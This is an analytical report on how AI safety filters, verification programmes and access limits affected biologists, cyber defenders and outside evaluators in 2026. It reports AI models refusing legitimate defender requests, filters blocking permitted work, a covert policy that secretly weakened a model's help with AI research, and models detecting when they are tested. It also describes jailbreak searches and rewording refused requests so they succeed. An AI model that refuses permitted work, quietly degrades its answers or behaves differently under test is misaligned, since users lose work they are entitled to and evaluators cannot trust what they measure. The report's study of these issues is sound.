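Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced an update in September 2026, includes scores that suggest how much the filters reduce coding performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different filters, scored 60.9%. If the filters explain the whole gap, they prevented about one in twelve of the successes the model would otherwise have had. The loss in everyday programming could be smaller or larger, depending on how often the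 work resembles hacking.

Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect the cybersecurity filter to interrupt them about 60% less often per session in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from allowing the model to look for security flaws. In the invented example, a 60% lower chance of a false alarm on each request would reduce the risk of at least one false alarm in a 500-request task from 39% to about 18%.

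### How much biologists lost

A fallback to Opus 4.8 hardly matters to a schoolchild asking about giraffes, because Opus 4.8 can answer that too, but it mattered more to researchers. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had made parts of the company's own drug-design work about ten times faster.

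The developer made these claims about its own product, and the tenfold figure does not compare Mythos with Opus. But if the claims are even roughly right, a biologist sent to Opus lost much of what made the new model useful to her.

Anthropic's own scientists had no such restriction. *Claude accelerates protein design*, published by Anthropic that summer, reports results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models. Most outside researchers could not yet try the same methods when the article came out. In it, the company acknowledged that it was blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model, and called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities.

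### The case for a broad filter

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might try to use them. It gave the example of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

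The purpose of biological research is often hard to tell from a request. Anthropic points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can therefore present a weapons project as medical research, and a classifier cannot check what happens in the laboratory.

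In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found cases in which people could have used its systems towards developing biological weapons. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), the claim met some scepticism. A person whose request could help with a weapon may not have wanted one. Such cases are a reason for caution about what the model can do, but they do not show how many of the people the filter stopped were dangerous.

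Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the broad filter in June. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 still had the model she would have had during a delay, while people in other fields gained a better one. But she had to deal with the interruptions and any charges for blocked requests.

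The argument weakens the longer a broad filter lasts, and it leaves out the option of admitting known research institutions from the start. At launch, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers and companies would get access "in the coming weeks". It had enrolled the first participants by the release of Fable 5.1, about twelve weeks later. Both models were suspended for part of that time, but biologists still waited much longer than other customers.

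A precise filter is useful only if it also stops attackers. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably defeat the filters, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The filters were a serious obstacle, but Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak.

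### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The change mainly helped people with everyday questions. Fable could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, help students with biology and give doctors more support with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

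The size of the improvement depends on which requests the 85% covers. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, but when it announced Fable 5.1, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 80 of every 100 fallbacks had come from elementary questions and 20 from research, cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 12 of them and all 20 of the research ones. The total would fall by 68%, but a virologist asking research questions would see no improvement.

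Repeating the anonymous MMLU test would be an inexpensive independent check on the elementary questions, but it would need more than 15 questions per subject. Finding out whether professionals had benefited would require a separate set of research tasks.

### Access in October and November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the new filters were as robust as the old ones.

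If the reductions of 85% and 40% applied to the same requests, a group of users who had 100 biology fallbacks in June would have had about nine in November. The company had corrected many of the mistakes that affected students and patients, but it largely kept its deliberate restrictions on research, and Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks.

Researchers can get around that restriction by applying to the Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic's verified access scheme for biologists. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By mid-November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, though Anthropic still had to vet their organisations. A biologist at a pharmaceutical company is better placed to apply than an independent one, who may have no organisation to vouch for her even if her research is just as harmless.

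OpenAI has a similar programme for institutions that already have service agreements with it. The company concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". A biologist who changes supplier may therefore still need approval.

The restrictions have also spread to newer Claude models below Fable. Opus 5 handles biology questions without a fallback, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the more capable Opus 5.5 has biology filters similar to Fable's. When those filters block a dual-use request in virology, toxicology or molecular design, the request goes to Opus 5. An unverified researcher in these fields may therefore keep getting answers from Opus 5 while colleagues in other fields move to better models.

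Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. The filters therefore lowered the score by only 0.7 percentage points across the whole test. But a researcher whose own task triggered them would get help from Opus 5, which scored 29.0% on the same test in Anthropic's September results, less than half of Fable 5.2's score.

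## Refusals to cyber defenders and the identity checks that lift them

A security team that finds a strange program on a hospital server has to work out what it does, how it got in and whether other servers have the same weakness. A criminal preparing to attack the hospital might ask an AI model almost the same questions.

Most security work overlaps with attack. Defenders read malware (malicious software) to learn how to remove it, and attackers read it to copy its methods. Both look for vulnerabilities, flaws in programs that let an intruder in. Defenders also write exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, to learn which flaws are serious enough to repair first. A single request rarely shows who owns the target computer. Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and says its generally available models block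 most cyber work.

### Student defenders and three models from 2024

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI counted how often AI models refused to help people known to be defenders. They collected 2,390 exchanges, each with one question and one answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

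The models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests about analysing logs, which seldom involve attack methods. The paper doesn't include the number of requests in each category. The figure for hardening may come from very few requests, since 7 refusals out of 16 would round to 43.8%.

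A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including plain refusals such as "I can't help" and warnings such as "potentially malicious". A useful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain "potentially malicious", so the program may have overstated the refusal rate, particularly for malware analysis. Campbell's *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's total also includes evasive and vague answers.

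Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 responses. It had marked 100 of them as refusals, while the readers counted 70. The two methods agreed on 160 responses, so the program wrongly marked 35 as refusals and missed five. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That is doubtful, because a random 200 responses would have included only about 24 marked as refusals, so the sample probably contained a much higher share of them than the full collection. If the same error rates applied to all 2,390 exchanges, the mistakes would almost cancel out and the true rate would still be about 12%.

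### Attack words and claims of authority

Requests containing one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. The paper's main finding, that such words made refusal 2.72 times as likely, comes from this comparison. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the groups contained different requests, sorted by a keyword search, and those that mentioned exploits may have asked for riskier help.

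The published rates also imply that only about one request in 20 contained an attack word. Those requests account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals had some other cause. Campbell and colleagues also found that the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals better than attack words and claims of authority did (0.827 against 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The models were probably reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests instead of a list of forbidden words.

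The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or something similar, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these mentions and resubmitted the requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. In one case, a student wanted a program for a competition try-out that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused to write it, but agreed when "challenge" replaced the mention of a competition. The original refusal is easy to defend, since the student was asking for an attack tool.

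The evidence that claims of authority backfire is fairly weak. The keyword search counted "pentest" as a sign of authorisation, so it could include requests to break into something that made no claim of permission. The fall to 13.7% represents only about a dozen requests. Campbell and colleagues describe rewording requests that a model had already refused, but some of those might have succeeded on a second try unchanged. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authority, seems to come from about ten requests.

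Still, the claims didn't help, and there is good reason for a model to ignore them, since an attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can. Campbell therefore wants the system to signal authorisation to the model, instead of the user stating it in the request.

A student competition is also an imperfect guide to professional work. The students had little time and could rephrase a refused question, whereas an automated security agent might stop when refused, or leave a server exposed and report the job as finished. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusals with its score but published no result, so the study doesn't show that refusals weakened anyone's defense. It also included no requests from attackers, so it didn't measure the benefit of refusing. Newer models have replaced all three models in the study, and Fable 5 relies on separate classifiers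 that the study didn't test.

### Complaints about Fable 5

On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected complaints about the model's filters, mostly from people who work with cryptocurrency. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move digital money, so developers have them audited to find flaws before thieves do.

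Joseph Delong, who runs the payments company Colossus Pay, said Fable "outright refuses to do a smart contract audit". A developer known as Banteg said the filter blocked every security-related request. Taylor Monahan, a cryptocurrency security specialist, thought the new model changed nothing for the average security worker and noted that its safeguards differed from the ones people were used to evading on Opus. Zeng Jiajun, founder of a wallet-recovery tool, found Fable too sensitive even for building an ordinary Ethereum application.

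Only Zeng's complaint clearly describes a false positive. The others were about a deliberate restriction, since Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work. A few public complaints can't show how often this happened. Fable answered all 15 questions on computer security in the anonymous exam test, but the complaints show that a filter can allow textbook questions and still block security work.

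By October, Anthropic said anyone could use its general models to look for flaws in their own code and repair known ones. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer was using Claude Code the following month when it found a security flaw in his product. The repair needed only one line, but a filter stopped the work. By Anthropic's description, he shouldn't have needed special permission. He looked at the application for an exemption, but objected to the wait, the identity check and the rules on storing his data, so he turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. GLM confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

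### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began by choosing a few large organisations. Project Glasswing, which started on 7 April 2026, gave them access to the unreleased Claude Mythos model so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) named some of the first members. In June the project grew from about 50 organisations to 150 in more than 15 countries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026). The new members included water, power and healthcare organisations.

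The Cyber Verification Program was open to applications but originally covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), allowed the customer to do basic penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and to look for flaws that companies pay people to report. Ransomware development, mass theft of data and systems for controlling hacked computers remained blocked. The approval applied to one account, and Anthropic could narrow or withdraw it after monitoring how the customer used the model.

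CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October. Glasswing members moved into the least restricted of three new tiers. OpenAI has a similar scheme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows the position in late November and early December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Main restriction | Target wait |
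|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | No penetration testing | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | No tests of high-risk safety systems | Two weeks, with delays because of demand |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | No extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage | None set |
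| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Ordinary filters on the newest models | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, specialised cyber models | Separate approval for the strongest cyber model | None given |

Anthropic tested its access tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, using ten exercises that require a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of 50 attempts at each level. Without verification, the filters blocked every attempt at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. Its success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV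 Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

Red Team Access therefore seems to remove the obstacle completely for this kind of work. The 46 blocks under Defense Access are harder to interpret. They could mean that the tier works as intended, because the exercises measure attack skills, which it is supposed to restrict. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks malware analysis that Anthropic has approved, which a hospital analyst would want to know.

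### What an applicant has to provide

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the images. Anthropic says it can view them there, for example during an appeal, but does not copy them. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work.

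Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A company's own testing team has to document its security programme, name its leader, and show certificates, published work or an edited test report. The company must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses devices it controls. At most 75 people may use the tier. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds this limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies.

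Approval can change how an organisation logs in. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use two-factor login and to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use a phishing-resistant second factor and can no longer use API keys. A company that runs an automatic code scan every night will have to change how its scanner logs in, much as researchers did when supercomputing centres introduced two-factor login.

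OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes a later expansion for people willing to provide further proof that they were defenders. In August, OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

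For access, an individual now needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone. Organisations fill in a form and complete a business check through Persona, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator then has to enable Daybreak for the relevant people or project. Daybreak is off by default in OpenAI's coding app, so users must also switch it on before making a request. Developers can specify the tier in a setting outside the text of the request, which is close to what Campbell recommended. The setting works only for a project that OpenAI has approved, so an attacker cannot get access just by entering it.

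Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. They normally face the same filters as everyone else on GPT-6 Astra, and always do on GPT-6.2 Astra unless their organisation has Red approval. OpenAI doesn't accept Red applications from individuals, so an independent researcher must choose between the newest model with ordinary filters and an older one with fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue members on Astra.

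### Losing access by mistake

In August 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. The company admitted the error, apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. According to OpenAI, people who failed verification at that time could not retry or appeal.

In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that he had been approved for more than a month before he lost access. The new check then found him ineligible, and support staff said they could not change the result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user described a conflict between two rules. OpenAI required a security setting that was unavailable for a work email account, so support staff suggested a personal account,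 which then failed verification.

These are two individual complaints, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not disclose. They do show that a wrong decision in an identity check can block months of a person's work, rather than the single task that a wrongly blocked request interrupts. By late November, OpenAI allowed a second attempt if the verification page offered one, although its support staff still could not overrule or explain a decision.

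### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only the lower tier from either company. Anthropic's Defense Access lets them confirm vulnerabilities and take part in bug bounty programmes, but writing exploits requires the Red Team tier. An independent researcher who finds a flaw may therefore get less help proving it is serious than an employee of a large testing company would.

Small testing firms can struggle to qualify for access. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof, including a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a new one-person consultancy would fail the registration-age and staffing requirements. Approved firms must apply separately before using the model for clients. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak access excludes security services sold to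 others, and OpenAI directs firms that sell them to a partner programme.

Foreign applicants have uneven chances. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest applicant can't remove them with better documents.

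Governments can more easily arrange their own access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the organisations with access. The Polish agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik routers, and later confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the agency had observed. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes a clear benefit from giving foreign defenders access.

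Defenders who can't let an AI company keep their data have had the most trouble with Anthropic's programme. A security firm may have promised its clients that nobody else will store their code, or may be examining malware that contains stolen records. Anthropic wants to keep the data to check for misuse. An earlier Anthropic application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with "zero data retention". Anthropic later suggested creating a separate workspace with storage turned on, but this would not help a firm whose contracts forbid storage altogether.

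Since October, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it in the verification programme. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies hold the stored data in cloud systems they control, but this was not yet available at the start of December. The engineer who turned to GLM was therefore right that most applicants must accept storage, though not all. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, so joining Daybreak neither grants zero retention nor necessarily ends it.

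Some people can get the results of a stronger model without joining these programmes. Anthropic's enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. In October Anthropic (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Because scans need little specialist work, they suit a volunteer with a small project. They are less useful during a break-in, when the defender has to keep asking new questions.

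### The numbers to November 2026

OpenAI said that "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarised reports from November. Anthropic's guide gives no total for its merged programme. Judging the burden would also require knowing how many people applied, how long they waited and how many gave up. Anthropic's changing response targets suggest that demand was hard to manage. A help page from before the October changes gave a target of two business days. Anthropic later extended this to seven, then set separate targets for each tier.

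The programmes' output is better documented. Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high severity. The total is approximate because the members' figures come from 33 survey reports and the organisations sorted their findings differently. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws a less capable model would have found, which an unverified defender would need to know.

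### Do the filters help attackers?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can choose a model without safeguards or retrain one to stop refusing, while a company's security staff usually have to use approved products. The engineer with the one-line flaw made the same complaint. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open models.

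The complaint is strongest for defenders who can't use those open models. A hospital may forbid staff to send code to an unfamiliar provider and may have no computer powerful enough to run a large model. An independent developer has more freedom, and GLM 5.3 was good enough for the engineer's repair. If he and an attacker both use GLM, the filter on Claude has denied both of them a hosted model that may be stronger, so the attacker doesn't have a better tool than he does.

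Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much stronger the hosted model is than free ones. If a free model can carry out the same attack, filtering the hosted one mostly wastes defenders' time. If the free model is much weaker, the filter keeps attackers without verified accounts from using the better one, and verification gives approved defenders an advantage. Campbell and colleagues didn't compare the attack skills of open and hosted models, and repairing one simple flaw is a poor test of whether GLM could plan a long break-in. Anthropic expected Mythos's lead to be temporary and described Glasswing as giving defenders time before similar models became widely available.

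Identity checks will also let some attackers through. PYMNTS reported a survey in which 58% of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue had faced AI-generated documents or deepfake attacks in the previous year. A forged ID might defeat the check for the lower tier, and a criminal could take over an approved customer's account. These risks are a good reason to require security keys and monitor use after approval, though both add to the burden on honest members.

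Fast approval matters more as open models improve. Suppose someone publishes a serious flaw on a Monday and attackers begin using an open model to exploit it that afternoon. A small company that applies for Defense Access the same day might be approved on Wednesday, but a firm that needs Red Team Access could wait more than two weeks. Defenders can avoid the delay by applying before an emergency if they know they will need permission, but the engineer learned this only when the filter stopped his repair.

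## Access for outside evaluators and academic AI researchers

Evaluators and academic researchers want to study what a model can do, how it might misbehave and whether its developer's safety claims are true, whereas verification programmes serve people who want a model's help with a particular job. Evaluators may work for non-profit testing groups, universities or commercial auditors, but the company they are examining usually decides how much access they get.

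### Levels of access

| Access | What an outsider can do | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Type messages into the company's app | Whether ordinary users get false or dangerous answers |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of requests automatically | How often the model fails, and how it compares with others |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on her own examples, on the company's servers | Whether someone could remove its refusals or bring out hidden abilities |
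| Internal activations | Read the numbers the model computes while it answers | Why it answers as it does, and whether it recognises a test |
| Weights | Run and alter a complete copy | Almost anything about the finished model, without asking permission for each experiment |

Researchers need more than the finished model's weights to answer some questions. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what else they may need: the base model (an earlier version, before the company trains it to act as an assistant), older models, and details of the training data and computing power. Older models help researchers predict what future ones will do, but companies often withdraw them.

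Evaluators who use chat or an ordinary API have black-box access, meaning they see only what goes into the model and what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit and describes several advantages. The same test works on any model regardless of how it was built, the results show how the system behaves in practice, and the developer runs fewer risks than with deeper access.

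Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An evaluator who can only send queries has to guess which ones will expose a problem. If a model gives dangerous advice only when a message contains a particular phrase, she could send a million messages without finding it. Access to the model's internals can help her search for the phrase systematically, and fine-tuning may reveal an ability that the model's refusals normally hide.

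The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit can be too little for a rigorous one. The case for deeper access has become stronger since 2024 because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, discussed this problem in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may not know whether it would behave the same way outside the test.

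Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report on "structured access" explored ways for outsiders to study a model under controlled conditions without receiving its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report, among others, for the conclusion that existing APIs were too shallow and inflexible for much research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators also need information about the model and enough time. It links these needs to the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give evaluators adequate resources.

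### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, according to Axios, evaluators often had to share one API connection with a usage cap. Some had only days to examine a model before its release, down from weeks previously.

The two limits make each other worse. Suppose a connection allows 60 requests a minute and six testers share it equally. One of them wants to run 200 tasks five times each, at 300 requests per run, for a total of 300,000 requests. This would take about three and a half days if she had the connection to herself, but almost 21 days with her one-sixth share. If the model comes out in five days, she can finish only 240 of her 1,000 runs.

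She would still get a fair idea of the model's average performance, but could easily miss rare behaviour. If the model does something dangerous in one run out of 300, she has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs. With 240 runs, the chance falls to 55%.

Even with more generous access, outside evaluators would still find some tests expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) based on unpublished software flaws. He said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against governments.

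Companies grant early access voluntarily. Chan said testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he thought this led to the short testing periods and limited connections. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may reasonably worry about losing access to the next model.

### A safe harbor for researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with an AI company can lose access for testing its model. To find out whether the model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the request may break the company's rules. The company may then close the researcher's account, or the researcher may fear legal action.

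*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to protect good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would not take legal action against such research if it followed established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the same research from account bans. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that companies not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

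An attacker can also claim to be a researcher, so someone would still have to judge each case. But under the proposal, a company could keep its filters against dangerous questions and still let a researcher appeal to an independent body before losing an account that her project depends on.

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders better access in September 2026, they negotiated contracts with selected organisations rather than offering a safe harbor. The contracts give invited evaluators much more than a safe harbor would, but they do not protect an uninvited researcher, such as a doctoral student, from a ban.

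### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, caused a different problem for AI researchers. In its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately made Fable give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. This included work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them.

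According to the original text, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations or fine-tune a small part of the model. Anthropic expected these changes to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

A restriction that affects 0.03% of traffic can still disrupt the few organisations behind that traffic. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and they each used Fable as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened Fable on 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%.

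AI researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Understanding AI reported that critics feared the policy would hold back academic research.

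By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the restriction visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June, with flagged requests visibly falling back to an Opus model, as they did under Fable's other filters.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself because it worried about speeding up rival developers who might not have comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a classifier can also stop people who ignore the terms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends a visible restriction as legitimate even if Anthropic's motives are partly commercial. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have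 preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

A hidden restriction is worse for researchers than a visible one because they cannot tell whether a bad answer comes from the model's limits or from the restriction. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable for 40 improvements to a program that trains language models, and 12 of them work. A hidden restriction has spoiled 20 of the answers, so she wrongly concludes that Fable succeeds 30% of the time. If the restriction were visible, she would know that Fable had answered only 20 requests normally and succeeded on 12, or 60%. Even 60% might not be Fable's unrestricted success rate on all 40, because the restriction may have affected the hardest requests.

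A researcher whose requests Anthropic altered without telling her may spend days rewriting her prompts or looking for a mistake in her own code, whereas a visible block would let her switch to another model at once. Researchers whose requests Anthropic never altered would still wonder whether it had whenever Fable gave a poor answer. An evaluator testing whether Fable could speed up AI research would underestimate its ability, and could judge the model safer than it is, unless Anthropic gave her an unrestricted version.

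Secrecy has one advantage for the company. Someone building a rival model can learn from a visible block which requests to reword, but may follow bad advice if the block is hidden. However, Anthropic had announced the policy on page 13 of the system card, so a determined rival would probably have read it and checked Fable's answers against another model's. A student using Fable for her thesis was much less likely to know that she needed to check its answers.

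### Benchmark scores from two models

Fable's visible filters also made the model hard to evaluate. When a filter blocked a question sent through the API, an evaluator could count the question as wrong, or let Opus 4.8 answer it and publish a score that partly reflected Opus's performance. Claude Code switched to Opus automatically but recorded the change in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with Opus's work.

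*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testing organisations handled tasks on which Fable was blocked. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Opus took over about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. It counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score of 64.9, which was the highest in the index. If Fable would have led Opus by as much on the blocked tasks as on the rest, its published lead over Opus was about 8% too small.

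Vals AI reported that the filters blocked nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

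The 37.6-percentage-point difference on GPQA comes from questions that Fable's filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Fable therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself, and it must have got at least 89% of those right. Its rank of 94th greatly understates its knowledge of science, but its rank of second includes another model's answers to more than a third of the questions.

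On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 22.0% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had corresponding scores of 23.8% and 24.0%, so the filters widened Fable's deficit but did not cause it. When Opus took over partway, the pass rate was 17.6%. Fable's three rates would fit a takeover on about 15% of tasks rather than 35%, so the evaluators may have calculated the figures from different sets of tasks.

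The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The foundation keeps some of its questions secret because a company that had them could train a model to answer them. The rule was a particular obstacle for evaluators with private tests.

Scores with and without the filters serve different purposes. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how it will perform with the filters on. Someone judging the danger from stolen weights needs to test the model without them, because a thief could run it without Anthropic's classifiers. Scores with filters also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, the June science results no longer applied to the product customers were using.

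### Why companies limit access

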